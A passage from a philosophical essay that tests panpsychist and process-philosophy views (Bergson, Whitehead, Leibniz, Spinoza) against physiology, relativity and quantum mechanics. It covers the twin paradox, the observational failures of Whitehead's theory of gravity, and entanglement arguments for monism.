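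Others accepted the link between causing and feeling but used it to argue against causes in matter. Thomas Reid thought that only a being with will and intelligence can have active power, and concluded that God must move lifeless things. The physicist Ernst Mach hoped that scientists would give up the idea of cause, partly because he thought it a relic of animism. The equations of physics fit Mach's hope fairly well, since they relate quantities and contain no term for effort. A panpsychist who relies on felt effort therefore has to show that lifeless things have causal powers beyond what these equations describe, and that our own causal powers are typical.

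### Looking for the mind's effects in living tissue

James also argued that feelings must have effects, because otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food is pleasant. An animal that enjoyed being burned but fled from fire anyway would survive just as well. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2026) takes this argument as one reason to look for new laws of physics connected with consciousness. He puts the probability of such laws at 0.2. He accepts that current physics describes living creatures very well and that nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly, so any new effects would have to be very subtle.

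Kent's figure seems too high to me. James's coincidence doesn't require new laws. A physicalist says pain is the brain state that makes us withdraw, so there aren't two separate things to coincide, and Mørch explains the match by the nature of pain. New laws alone wouldn't explain it, because they could just as easily have linked fleeing from fire with pleasure. Kent admits he is still struggling even to sketch a theory in which consciousness has effects and also suits our needs, but he is right that the matter is worth testing.

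In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner kept dogs in a sealed chamber and found that the heat they gave off matched the energy in their food to within about 1 per cent. This counts against a large supply of mental energy, but not against Bergson's spark. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so a 1 per cent error is about 1 watt, or 1 joule per second. Opening one of the tiny channels that let charged atoms into a nerve cell takes only about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, far too little for such an experiment to detect.

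Papineau's claim that physiologists found no special forces rests on finer measurements than Rubner's. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre at different voltages. Without assuming any mental force, they calculated from these figures that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, close to the measured speed of 21.2. Goff, who rejects physicalism, told Carroll in 2019 that an immaterial mind acting on the brain would show up in neuroscience, as if "a poltergeist was playing with the brain".

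But Hodgkin and Huxley worked on fibres removed from the squid, so they would have missed a force that acts only in a conscious animal. Brain scanners provide a check on conscious people. An MRI machine picks up radio waves from hydrogen nuclei in the head, at a frequency that depends on how magnetic the nuclei are. This frequency is the same for a person's head as for a bottle of water, to within a few parts in a million. If being in a conscious brain shifted the frequency by much more than that, hospital staff would have noticed. But we can't learn from this how likely a particular nerve cell is to fire.

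A better test for Bergson and Whitehead would use the channels in nerve cells, which open and close at random. Researchers could record the same kind of channel in an animal when it was awake and when it was under anaesthetic, keeping the temperature, voltage and chemistry the same. Suppose the channel would otherwise be open half the time, and the animal's mind raises this to 50.1 per cent. In 10,000 independent observations, researchers would find the channel open about 10 extra times, too few to distinguish from the chance variation of about 50. In 100 million observations, they would find it open about 100,000 extra times, which is twenty times the chance variation of 5,000.

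An excess like that would support Bergson and Whitehead if it varied with what the animal was doing or feeling and nobody could explain it by ordinary chemistry. Nobody seems to have done this experiment on conscious animals with anywhere near enough precision. Kent's proposals include experiments on living organisms and a search for unexpected outputs from quantum computers.

A negative result would not quite refute Bergson or Whitehead, because neither said how large the effect should be. Their followers could always say that the effect was too small for the experiment to detect. For an experiment to be able to prove them wrong, they would have to predict the size of the effect beforehand.

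## Time: the process philosophers and relativity

In 1922 Bergson and Whitehead both made claims about relativity that experiments could check, though they never said how strongly minds should affect nerve cells. Bergson wrongly denied that a space traveller could come home younger than a twin who had stayed behind, and Whitehead published a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity that was also wrong. Whether relativity also refutes their belief that new events really come into being is a separate question.

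### Walking towards Andromeda

That belief seems to need a present moment that is the same everywhere and separates what has happened from what has not. Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) has no such moment. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone who moves at a constant velocity. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving train. A passenger finds that the light reaches both ends at once. Someone on the platform finds, equally correctly, that it reaches the rear first, because the light has the same speed for them but the rear of the train is moving toward it.

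At everyday speeds, two people disagree about what is happening "now" in a distant place by their relative speed times the distance, divided by the square of the speed of light. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. For someone walking towards it at one metre a second:

- The walker's speed is about 1/300,000,000 of the speed of light.
- 2,500,000 years ÷ 300,000,000 = about 0.0083 years, or 3 days.

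If you stand still while a friend walks past you towards Andromeda, your friend's "now" in that galaxy is three days later than yours. For someone walking the other way, it is three days earlier. None of you could notice the difference, because light from events there at those times will not arrive for 2.5 million years.

### The block universe

In 1967 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used this result to argue that future events are already real. The Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Durations and Simultaneities* summarises his reasoning, which applies to Andromeda as follows:

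1. Whatever is happening now, relative to a person, is real for that person.
2. Your friend is passing you now, so your friend is real for you.
3. Relative to your friend, some event in Andromeda is happening now that you would date three days ahead.
4. Nobody's "now" is special, so whatever is real for someone who is real for you is also real for you.
5. So that event is real for you, although it is in your future.

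The same reasoning applies to someone in Andromeda who is present at that event and walking towards us at one metre a second. That person's "now" on Earth is another three days later, so your breakfast six days from today is already real. Philosophers call the resulting picture the block universe, in which past, present and future events all exist equally and nothing objectively comes into being.

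Howard Stein replied in 1968 that Putnam had no reason to make reality depend on simultaneity, which varies with how people move. Stein asked instead what has become real *as of* a particular event. He answered that this includes only the event itself and everything that could have influenced it by a signal no faster than light. All observers agree on which events these are, however they are moving.

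In 1991 Stein proved that his definition of "having become" is the only one that depends solely on the geometry of special relativity and meets three conditions. First, every event has become as of itself. Second, if one event has become as of a second, and the second as of a third, then the first has become as of the third. Third, at least one past event has become, but not all events have.

One drawback of the definition is that nothing that happened in Andromeda in the last 2.5 million years has become as of your present moment. Stein also showed only that becoming is compatible with relativity, not that anything becomes, so a believer in the block universe can accept everything he proved and treat it as permanent facts about the block.

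### Bergson meets Einstein

According to Canales in *Einstein, Bergson, and the Experiment that Failed*, Bergson and Einstein met at the Société française de philosophie in Paris on 6 April 1922. Bergson said he had come to listen, but his colleagues pressed him to speak. According to Vinck in *Revisiting the Einstein-Bergson debate*, Bergson accepted Einstein's physics but argued that it is compatible with a single time shared by everything.

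Bergson started from the ordinary idea that two events are simultaneous when we can take in both in one act of attention. A train passenger can hear music and watch the fields go by without splitting the experience in two. Einstein compared distant events with clocks, but someone still has to see that a watch's hand points to seven as the train comes in. Bergson thought this kind of simultaneity was absolute. He joked that intelligent microbes would disagree, because the watch and the train would be far apart to them, and they would insist on synchronising clocks of their own.

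The microbes would be right. If the watch is one metre from the train, someone walking past at one metre a second and someone standing still will differ by about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds on the time between the train's arrival and the watch reading. That is too little to matter to a traveller, but only events at the same place and time are simultaneous for everyone, so the simultaneity Bergson relied on is a very good approximation, not absolute.

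Einstein answered that there is no philosopher's time, "only a psychological time different from that of the physicist". He did not address how these two times are related, which was what Bergson wanted to discuss. He also divided nature in the way Whitehead had criticized about two years earlier.

### Peter and Paul

Bergson published *Duration and Simultaneity* a few months later. When two people move past each other at a constant speed, each calculates that the other's clock is running slow. Bergson argued that they cannot both be right about the time the other lives through. He compared the slowing to perspective in painting, where an artist paints a distant person small without believing that the person has shrunk. Bergson concluded that the time people live through is the same for everyone.

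Bergson then applied this reasoning to a round trip. Paul leaves the Earth in a projectile at 0.99995 times the speed of light, turns round, and returns after his twin Peter has lived for 200 years. According to relativity, Paul's time is √(1 − 0.99995²), or about 1/100, of Peter's, so he has aged only two years. Bergson denied this, arguing that from Paul's point of view the Earth flies away and comes back, so if Peter lives through 200 years, Paul must too.

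Bergson's mistake was to treat the turn as symmetrical. The distance between the twins changes in the same way for both, but Paul's engine fires and presses him into his seat, while Peter feels nothing. Bergson answered that people feel a jolt only because they are made of many parts that have to keep their positions, and that acceleration would be reciprocal for two simple particles in empty space. Vinck replies that a particle does not change course by itself. If a third particle hits one of the two, the collision happens only to that one.

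Whitehead solved the puzzle correctly in a symposium of 1923, as the Whitehead Encyclopedia explains. He pointed out that Paul changes his state of motion when he turns, and so changes which events on Earth count as "now" for him. With Bergson's figures, and a turn that takes almost no time, Paul's reckoning goes like this:

- **On the way out**, Paul lives for one year and calculates that Peter lives for 1/100 of a year, or 3.65 days.
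- **At the turn**, Paul's "now" on Earth jumps forward by about 199.98 years.
- **On the way back**, Paul lives for another year and Peter for another 3.65 days.

In total, 200 years pass for Peter, and nothing special happens to him when Paul turns. The jump is the same effect as in the Andromeda example, but with Paul moving at nearly the speed of light.

In October 1971 the physicists Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating tested the prediction by flying four caesium atomic clocks round the world on airliners, once eastwards and once westwards. Clocks run faster higher up, where they are less deep in the Earth's gravity. They also run slower the faster they move. Because the Earth turns eastwards, a plane flying east moves faster than the ground, as measured from a non-rotating point at the Earth's centre, and a plane flying west moves more slowly. The table gives the gain or loss compared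 with clocks on the ground, in billionths of a second.

| Direction | Effect of height | Effect of speed | Predicted total | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | +144 | −184 | −40 ± 23 | −59 ± 10 |
| West | +179 | +96 | +275 ± 21 | +273 ± 7 |

In 2014 a team at Darmstadt in Germany reported a much more exact test of the effect of speed. They used lasers to measure the vibrations of lithium ions circling a storage ring at about a third of the speed of light. Relativity predicts that these ions vibrate about 6 per cent more slowly than ions at rest, and the measurements agreed with the prediction to within about two parts in a billion.

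### What Bergson could have kept

Bergson was right that nobody feels time slow down. If Paul's thoughts slow down along with his clock, nothing seems slow to him, and the twins discover the difference only when they meet and compare clocks. Physics World's *Confused by the twin paradox* also separates this point from Bergson's error. But the point fits badly with his claim in *Time and Free Will* that conscious beings would notice if everything in the universe sped up together.

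Bergson could also have said that time really passes for each twin. Savitt (2020), in *What Bergson Should have said to Einstein*, argues that events follow one another along each twin's path through space-time, so each twin has a genuine time of his own. Savitt thinks this reply would have spared us the "confused idea" that relativity describes a static block. Kügler (2020), in *What Bergson should have said about special relativity*, thinks Bergson knew that the theory allows for duration in this form but held on to a single time mainly because he trusted intuition and common sense.

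Bergson had to give up that single time. He had imagined conscious beings scattered throughout the universe, each sharing part of its surroundings with its neighbours, so that step by step they would all share one duration. But a row of observers at rest relative to the Earth would disagree with a row moving past them about what is happening in Andromeda now. The twins also live through different amounts of time between parting and meeting again.

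Vinck, following the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, defends a subtler version. Whenever we imagine two durations together, we take up a third point of view that includes both, so they always belong to one whole. This may be true of how we imagine things, but Paul could still live for two years while Peter lives for 200, which Bergson denied. *Time as Form* points out that Savitt's kind of solution has a drawback too, because the time each individual clock measures does not capture the present that we seem to share with things around us.

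Bergson never publicly admitted the mistake. In a 1924 letter he called relativity "a very great advance" for philosophy as well as physics, and he allowed new printings of the book until 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his friend Édouard Le Roy, who wrote in 1953 that Bergson had dropped the subject because he didn't know enough mathematics to follow the general theory.

### Whitehead's theory of gravity

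Whitehead accepted special relativity but not Einstein's general theory of 1915, in which gravity is a curvature of space-time that varies with the matter nearby. The Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Physics and Relativity* explains his objection. We can say how far away a star is without knowing everything that lies in between, and he thought this was possible only if space-time has the same structure everywhere. He also thought we could not compare measurements made in different places if the geometry varied between them.

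This objection is weak. Surveyors can map a hilly island by measuring many small triangles, without assuming it is flat, and physicists can measure curved space-time in a similar way. Astronomers who photograph stars near the eclipsed Sun compare the angles at which light arrives at the telescope, so they don't need to assume that space near the Sun is uniform.

In *The Principle of Relativity* (1922), Whitehead kept space-time flat and treated gravity as a physical influence that crosses it at the speed of light. Desmet (2011), in *Putting Whitehead's Theory of Gravitation in Its Historical Context*, traces the idea to Hermann Minkowski, who in 1908 had compared the pull between masses to the forces between electric charges. To find out how gravity affects a clock on Earth, Whitehead's method goes roughly as follows:

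1. Start with the flat space-time of special relativity.
2. Find where each mass was when an influence travelling at the speed of light would have had to leave it to arrive now. For the Sun, that is its position about eight minutes ago.
3. Calculate a contribution from each mass, which is greater for heavier masses and smaller for more distant ones.
4. Add all the contributions to the flat geometry. The result is a second geometry, which governs how clocks tick and how planets and light move.

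For a single mass *M* at rest, the contribution is (2*GM*/*c*²*r*)(*c* d*t* − d*r*)², where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *c* the speed of light, *r* the distance from the mass, and d*t* and d*r* small steps in time and distance. Eddington noticed that redefining the time coordinate turns Whitehead's result into exactly Einstein's solution for a single mass. The two theories therefore predict the same bending of starlight by the Sun and, to any accuracy astronomers can measure, the same orbit for Mercury. For decades many physicists thought no experiment could distinguish them.

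Whitehead's and Einstein's theories differ when there are several masses. In Whitehead's theory the gravitational contributions of the masses add up, but in Einstein's the gravity of one body alters the gravity of another, so the combined effect is not a sum. The Earth itself consists of many separate masses, so the theories differ even about its gravity.

### Five failed tests

Clifford Will first argued in 1971 that observations refuted Whitehead's theory of gravity. *On the Multiple Deaths of Whitehead's Theory of Gravity*, which he and Gary Gibbons wrote in 2006, lists five failures of the theory.

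| Observation | What Whitehead's theory predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tides in the solid Earth | The pull of gravity depends slightly on direction relative to the galaxy, which causes extra tides | Prediction at least 100 times the experimental limit, and about 500 times on a detailed estimate |
| Laser measurements of the Moon's distance | The Earth and Moon fall towards the Sun at slightly different rates | Effect 400 times larger than the measurements allow |
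| A pair of orbiting neutron stars, PSR 1913+16 | The orbit slowly gets longer, by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per second | It gets shorter, by about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² seconds per second |
| The LAGEOS satellites | A combined drift of their orbits of about −49 thousandths of an arcsecond a year (Einstein: +60) | +67, with an error of about 25 per cent |
| The same pair of neutron stars | The pair speeds up as a whole with nothing pushing it | Timing rules this out by a factor of a million |

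Whitehead's theory fails most strikingly on the orbit of the two neutron stars, where it gets both the size and the direction of the change wrong. Einstein's theory passes all five tests. Damour reports in *Experimental Tests of Gravitational Theory*, a review revised in August 2025, that every gravitational experiment so far is compatible with general relativity.

Some of Whitehead's followers were slow to accept this. Fowler (1974), in *Disconfirmation of Whitehead's Relativity Theory*, objected that Will had treated the galaxy's whole mass as concentrated at the centre. He thought a more realistic distribution would change the predicted tides by a factor of 100. Gibbons and Will later repeated the calculation with a large halo of dark matter, and the predicted tides changed by only about a factor of two. The other four tests do not depend on the galaxy.

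Fowler's philosophical defence is better. He quoted Whitehead conceding that, if observations went against his own formula, he could use Einstein's and keep his general theory of nature. Nothing in *Process and Reality* depends on the 1922 equations. Actual occasions can prehend earlier occasions whether the space-time connecting them is flat or curved.

But Whitehead did lose his argument that measurement is impossible without a uniform geometry, since physicists now measure very accurately while using a theory that has none. He could still say that a flat space-time exists behind the curved one, but it would make no difference to any measurement. Because his metaphysics can adopt either formula, it also gets no support from the success of Einstein's.

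### Becoming without a universal present

Whitehead's later account of time fits relativity much better than his theory of gravity did. In *Process and Reality* he called two occasions contemporaries if neither influences the other. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event in Andromeda now is contemporary with everything on Earth from 2.5 million years ago to 2.5 million years from now. Your grandmother's wedding and your breakfast today are both contemporary with it, but not with each other, because the wedding influenced the breakfast.

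So no single set of contemporary events makes up the present of the whole universe, and Whitehead didn't need one. In his account, each occasion comes into being from its own past, which consists of the events that could have influenced it. On Stein's definition, these are the events that have become as of that occasion. Whitehead reached much the same view almost forty years before Stein, by thinking about causes instead of simultaneity.

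Whitehead's God is harder to reconcile with relativity, because God is supposed to feel every occasion as it ends. When two occasions are contemporaries, observers can disagree about which came first. If God feels them in a definite order, that order would single out a true "now", which no experiment has found. Whitehead's followers could say that God responds to each occasion locally, but then it is hard to see how God has a single experience of the whole world.

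Relativity therefore counts against Bergson's universal time, but not against Whitehead's view that becoming is local. It doesn't confirm Whitehead's view either, since it is also compatible with a block universe, in which all events exist equally, and it leaves open whether events are experiences. Spinoza would have the least trouble with a block universe, because his substance is eternal. Einstein admired Spinoza, as Vinck notes. But Spinoza also held that earlier events make later ones necessary, and a block universe doesn't require that.

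### Leibniz on space and time

In letters of 1715 and 1716 to Samuel Clarke, an ally of Newton, Leibniz argued that space is only the order of things that exist together, and time the order of things that follow one another. If God had created the whole universe a little further east, or an hour earlier, every distance and interval would be the same, so nobody could detect the change and God would have had no reason to prefer one arrangement. Leibniz concluded that these would all be the same universe. Newton had a strong reason to disagree. Water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides even when it is at rest relative to the bucket, which suggested to him that it was rotating relative to space itself.

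General relativity supports Leibniz in two ways. First, space-time is no longer a fixed container, because its shape depends on matter. Second, as Damour explains, the equations keep the same form under any change of coordinates. Physicists usually treat two solutions that differ only by shifting everything across space-time as the same universe.

In other ways the theory is closer to Newton. Some solutions to its equations contain gravitational waves but no matter. The equations also allow a single star to rotate, and bulge at its equator, in an otherwise empty universe, where Leibniz would say it has nothing to rotate relative to. His followers can answer that the gravitational field is itself one of the things that stand in relations, but the field then fills much of the role that Newton gave to space.

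Special relativity also causes trouble for Leibniz's definition of space, since observers who move differently disagree about which things exist at the same time. His idea of time fits relativity better. He wrote that one state is earlier than another if it contains the reason for the other, which is close to the order of cause and effect that all observers agree on. But since his monads don't really act on one another, he could not have explained this order by signals passing between them.

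### Physics without time

Some attempts to unite relativity with quantum theory raise a deeper problem. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation, *iħ* dΨ/d*t* = *H*Ψ, gives the rate at which a system's state Ψ changes, where *H* represents the system's energy and *ħ* is a constant of nature. When physicists apply the same method to the universe described by general relativity, they get the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, *H*Ψ = 0, which doesn't contain time.

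In 2018 the American philosopher Susan Schneider used theories of this kind against panpsychism. Experience as we know it takes time. Hearing a melody or feeling an itch involves change, and it is hard to imagine an experience that doesn't last at all. If the basic level of reality is timeless, nothing at that level can have experiences, so experience is not basic. Her objection is most serious for Bergson and Whitehead, because they made change basic.

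One reply is that nobody knows whether these theories are true. In causal set theory, a rival approach, space-time consists of separate events ordered by which ones can influence which others. In some versions new events come into being one after another, which resembles Whitehead's picture, although no experiment favours causal set theory either.

An equation without time can also describe a world that changes. Vinck describes the physicist Carlo Rovelli's view that basic physics relates changing quantities to one another, such as the position of a planet and the reading of a clock, without a universal time. Rovelli thinks it still "makes sense to think of becoming as real", if it is local. A Whiteheadian could accept this. But Rovelli also thinks that time as we experience it appears only when we describe very large numbers of particles without knowing their exact states. If so, an electron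 would have no experience that flows as ours does.

Vinck offers the Bergsonian reply that what physicists call time was always a kind of space, so real time loses nothing when the physicists' time drops out of their equations. This protects duration from any discovery in physics, but it also means that Bergson could no longer claim support from physics, as he tried to do in 1922.

A panpsychist could instead become a panprotopsychist and say that the basic ingredients are timeless and become experiences only where time appears. This is consistent, but it makes Strawson's argument harder to use. If time can arise from something timeless, a physicalist will ask why experience can't arise from something without experience. Strawson could answer that physicists may be able to deduce how clocks behave from a timeless theory, whereas nobody can deduce what an itch feels like. But if the passage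 of time as we experience it is more than the behaviour of clocks, as Bergson thought, physicists haven't deduced that passage either.

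## Quantum physics: events, possibilities and connected wholes

Relativity leaves open whether new events really come into being. Quantum mechanics looks more promising for process philosophers, because physicists can usually calculate only the chances of several outcomes, and then one of them happens. The theory also describes pairs of particles that have a definite state together but not individually, which seems to suit Spinoza. But physicists disagree about what kind of world the theory describes, and both parallels depend on who is right.

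### Superposition and measurement

Physicists call the two possible results of a spin measurement "up" and "down". If an electron can be in the state "up" and can also be in the state "down", it can be in a combination of the two, known as a superposition:

*ψ* = *a*(up) + *b*(down)

Squaring the sizes of *a* and *b* gives the chances of the two results. If both numbers are 1/√2, each chance is one half.

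On the usual view, an electron in this superposition has no definite vertical spin, rather than being up or down without our knowing which. It behaves differently from an electron picked from a batch that is half up and half down. If physicists turn their magnets sideways, every electron in the superposition goes to the same side, whereas only half of the mixed batch does.

Measurement is harder to understand. Under the Schrödinger equation, states change smoothly and superpositions never disappear. Suppose a pointer swings left if an electron is up and right if it is down. If the electron is in a superposition of up and down, the equation puts the pointer into a superposition of left and right. Arroyo, Nunes Filho and Moreira dos Santos (2024) explain in *Towards a process-based approach to consciousness and collapse in quantum mechanics* that adding a second device or a human observer only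 extends the superposition to include them. Yet people always see the pointer in one place. Either the quantum state leaves something out, or the equation sometimes fails and the state "collapses" to one result, or both results happen in different worlds.

### A pair more definite than its parts

Physicists can prepare two particles in a state called the singlet:

singlet = (1/√2) [(up, down) − (down, up)]

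In each bracket the first word describes the first particle and the second word its partner. The pair's total spin is exactly zero, and its state is as definite as quantum theory allows. But each particle taken alone is a 50/50 mixture, so someone measuring only one of them will get up half the time and down half the time, whichever direction they choose.

Changing the minus sign to a plus gives a different state of the pair, one of the triplet states. The table compares the two.

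| | Singlet (minus) | Triplet (plus) |
|---|---|---|
| Either particle alone | 50/50 in every direction | 50/50 in every direction |
| Both measured vertically | Always opposite | Always opposite |
| Both measured along the same horizontal direction | Always opposite | Always the same |

Taken one at a time, the particles are exactly alike in the two cases, but the pairs behave differently. So the states of the parts do not determine the state of the whole. Physicists call such particles entangled.

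Perhaps each particle secretly carries its own answers, like two gloves posted in separate boxes. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed how to test this idea. One version uses singlet pairs and three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

1. Measurements along the same direction always give opposite results. So each particle would need a fixed answer for each of the three directions, and its partner would need the opposite answers.
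2. There are three directions but only two possible answers, so at least two of a particle's answers must be the same.
3. If the experimenters choose two different directions at random, they will pick a matching pair at least one time in three, and the two particles will then give opposite results.
4. Quantum mechanics predicts opposite results only one time in four.

Experiments agree with quantum mechanics. In 2015 teams in Delft, Vienna and Boulder closed the main loopholes in earlier tests.

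This counts heavily against the view, which David Lewis hoped to defend, that separate facts about each place determine everything else. If separate particles have definite properties, one must be able to affect another instantly across any distance, though nobody could use this to send a message. Reductionists therefore have to count the joint state among the facts about the parts, or admit that some wholes have features that the parts don't determine. This doesn't refute physicalism, because the joint state of two electrons is as physical as the state of one.

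### Whitehead's atom

Whitehead knew an earlier form of quantum theory, in which atoms give out energy only in fixed amounts. In *Science and the modern world* he compared these amounts to coins. The smallest possible payment was a cent in America and a farthing in England. Similarly, each frequency of light has its own smallest amount of energy, which is proportional to the frequency.

Physicists at the time pictured electrons circling the nucleus on a few permitted tracks. Whitehead complained that this theory needed trolley-cars with a limited number of routes, whereas the old picture of matter supplied "horses galloping over prairies", free to take any path. He suggested that electrons and protons consist of standing electromagnetic waves, which he called primates. On his account, when an atom gives out light, a primate breaks up and becomes a travelling wave of the same frequency. The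 light comes in fixed amounts because the primate's energy does.

Whitehead compared a primate, his term for the most basic physical entity, to a tune, which needs a stretch of time to exist. A primate exists one whole vibration at a time, so he thought we should draw its path as "a series of detached dots". This idea became the model for what he later called actual occasions.

Whitehead admitted that the details would need recasting, and the whole model soon became obsolete as physicists discovered more kinds of particle and Heisenberg, Schrödinger and others produced the quantum mechanics still in use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whitehead's standing waves anticipated Schrödinger to some extent. It also reports that Charles Hartshorne showed Whitehead the 1927 paper in which Heisenberg set out his uncertainty principle, but that there is no evidence Whitehead seriously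 studied the new theory. Arthur (2026) argues that Whitehead misread quantum discontinuity. Quantum jumps persuaded Whitehead that becoming comes in indivisible steps, but a quantum state changes continuously as long as nothing disturbs it.

### Quantum events as actual occasions

The American physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony, in *Quantum Physics and the Philosophy of Whitehead* (1964), made the first careful comparison with the new theory. He found some striking agreements. Energy does come in units, physicists can create and destroy particles, and some events have no sufficient cause. But he also found several failures:

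- Whitehead thought that light starts out like particles and gradually becomes more like a wave. Yet starlight that has travelled for millions of years still knocks electrons out of metal in a telescope's photoelectric cell, as particles would.
- If each occasion inherits from all the earlier ones, old particles should differ from new ones. But a neutron's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't seem to depend on its age.
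- A finished occasion is definite in every respect, whereas a particle in a superposition is not.
- Whitehead thought that the state of a group follows from the states of its members, and entangled pairs break this rule.

Shimony proposed keeping the idea that the basic things have something like feeling, but letting them combine by quantum rules. There might be a single "field of feeling", with occasions as its quanta, much as photons are the quanta of the electromagnetic field. He had doubts about the proposal. It allows many separate centres of feeling but doesn't explain why there are any, and nobody seems to feel anything like a superposition. He later gave up Whitehead's philosophy, according to the abstract of a Perimeter Institute talk, *Quantum Physics and Whitehead's Philosophy a tribute to Abner Shimony* (2006). The talk proposed another change to Whitehead's philosophy to explain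 the results of entangled pairs.

The physicist Shimon Malin identified the collapse of a quantum state with concrescence, the process by which an occasion forms itself. Textbook collapse takes no time, which fits Whitehead's claim that the stages of concrescence don't follow one another in clock time. But when one particle of a singlet collapses, so does its partner, however far away. Whitehead held that contemporary occasions don't influence each other, so accepting Malin's idea means relaxing that rule or treating the two distant events as one occasion.

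In *Whiteheadian Process and Quantum Theory of Mind* (1998), the American physicist Henry Stapp also matched occasions to collapses. He compared them to Heisenberg's idea that something actual emerges from possibilities created by earlier events. Stapp added that someone must freely choose a question, such as which direction to measure, before there can be an answer, and that the known laws don't settle this choice. He thought the mind could steer the brain by choosing questions quickly.

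His argument relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which repeated observation controls how a system changes. Suppose the chance of finding a brain state shifted by a distance *d*, in suitable units, is *e* to the power −*d*². A single test for a shift of 3 would succeed about once in 8,100 attempts. If the same shift is divided into ten steps of 0.3, each tested in turn, the chance that every step succeeds is about 41 per cent. With 100 steps of 0.03, it is about 91 per cent.

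Physicists have confirmed the Zeno effect in trapped ions. But air, water and salts disturb a brain far more often than anyone could direct their attention, so it is unclear what effect a few extra questions would have. Stapp also concentrated on human experiences. He assumed the process occurs more widely, as Whitehead's view requires, but did not specify what the questions would be for an electron.

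In a 2004 book, Michael Epperson compared concrescence to decoherence, the process in which a system becomes entangled with its surroundings and its alternatives stop interfering with one another. He matched this to the way an occasion excludes some possibilities and gives weight to others. In *The Quantum Master and its Classical Emissary* (2024), the philosopher of physics Ruth Kastner insists that decoherence does not explain why one result happens. Epperson therefore has to add the step from several weighted possibilities to one fact, which is the step a Whiteheadian most wants to find in physics.

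Kastner defends a version of the transactional interpretation, which the physicist John Cramer proposed in 1986. In Kastner's version, a quantum state is a real possibility that exists outside space and time. A source such as an electron produces a field, other charged particles respond to it, and in the right conditions an actual event results. *On the Possibility of Cosmology* (2026) cites Kastner in arguing against "spacetime actualism", the view that only fully determinate events are real. Whitehead also contrasted possibilities with actual events, but his possibilities were timeless qualities such as redness, whereas Kastner's have a physical role. The interaction is also mutual in Kastner's version, while in Whitehead later occasions prehend earlier ones but not the reverse.

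Arroyo and colleagues try to rescue the idea that consciousness causes collapse by treating consciousness as a process instead of a substance. The idea is unpopular. Only two of 33 participants surveyed at a conference on quantum foundations gave the observer's consciousness a crucial role. Bell joked about whether the first collapse had to wait for a single-celled creature, or perhaps someone with a PhD. A Whiteheadian can answer Bell that experience existed from the beginning.

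The idea that occasions cause collapses creates a new problem. In 2019 physicists in Vienna reported sending molecules of about 2,000 atoms through a set of slits and finding the interference pattern expected if each molecule was in a superposition of paths. If every atom consisted of a rapid series of occasions, and each occasion made the atom's position definite, there would have been no pattern. So either occasions don't cause collapses, or hardly any occur inside a molecule in flight.

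### The fit depends on the interpretation

Collapse theories show how rare such events might have to be. Shimony had suggested changing the Schrödinger equation to include some chance, and in 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber did so in detail. In their theory, a single particle collapses to a definite place about once every 300 million years (10¹⁶ seconds). A pointer with 10²³ particles has ten million collapses a second, which explains why nobody sees it in two places. If these collapses are occasions, those of a lone electron are too far apart to resemble the repeating series Whitehead described.

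Other interpretations have no such collapses. In Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation, a system has properties only relative to whatever it interacts with, and the interactions are the basic events. QBists hold that a quantum state expresses someone's degrees of belief about what they will experience. In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state of the universe never collapses, and every outcome happens somewhere. In pilot-wave theory, which David Bohm developed in 1952, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them.

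| Interpretation | Are events basic? | Is the future open? | Does the whole come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | In some versions | Yes | Disputed, since collapses weaken entanglement without removing it completely |
| Relational | Yes | Yes | No; the universe has nothing outside it to have a state relative to |
| QBist | Yes, an agent's experiences | Yes | No; the state doesn't describe the universe |
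| Many-worlds | No | No; all outcomes happen | Yes |
| Pilot-wave | No; particles are | No | Not if the wave is only a law |

Rovelli's view comes closest to Whitehead's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the quantum world as "a world of events" in which a stone is a vibration that keeps its structure for a while. QBism is less close to Whitehead than its emphasis on experience may suggest, because its basic events are the experiences of agents who use the theory to place bets, and electrons are not such agents.

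Many-worlds and pilot-wave theory are deterministic, so they suit Spinoza and Leibniz better than Bergson or Whitehead. Both make the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so we cannot at present test by experiment whether the future is open.

*Quantum Mechanics without Observers* (Sulis, 2018) uses Whitehead's ideas to build a new theory, which derives quantum behaviour approximately from tiny occasions that nobody could observe. The theory has no role for observers or collapse, whereas Stapp made observers central. If Whitehead's ideas fit both theories, the success of either would be weak evidence for those ideas.

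### Is the universe the only basic thing?

The American philosopher Jonathan Schaffer used entanglement to argue that the universe is more basic than its parts. Calosi (2017), in *Quantum monism*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If you copied an entangled whole you would also copy its parts, but if you copied only the parts you would not copy the whole. So the whole is more basic.
2. The universe is an entangled whole.
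3. So the universe is more basic than any of its parts.
4. The most basic things together make up the universe, and no two of them overlap.
5. So the universe is the only most basic thing.

The singlet and the triplet illustrate the first step well. But someone who thinks the parts are basic could say that you must also copy the relation between the particles, and that a relation doesn't make the pair more basic than its members. The philosopher John Earman objected that entanglement depends on how one divides a system. In a hydrogen atom moving freely through space, the electron and the proton are entangled. If physicists instead describe the motion of the atom's centre of mass and the distance between the two particles, these need not be entangled.

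The second step assumes that the universe has a single quantum state, which Koons, Simpson and colleagues (2025) deny. Calosi adds that in pilot-wave theory the particles' positions never become entangled. If we treat the wave as a law that summarises how the particles move, then the particles are basic. In the many-worlds interpretation there is one basic thing, but ordinary objects may be patterns in the universal state rather than parts of it, so Schaffer's version doesn't quite follow. *One Magic Wave* reports that Schaffer and Jenann Ismael, and separately Alyssa Ney, claim that their arguments hold across many interpretations. Calosi's examples suggest that entanglement alone is not enough to support an argument that holds so widely.

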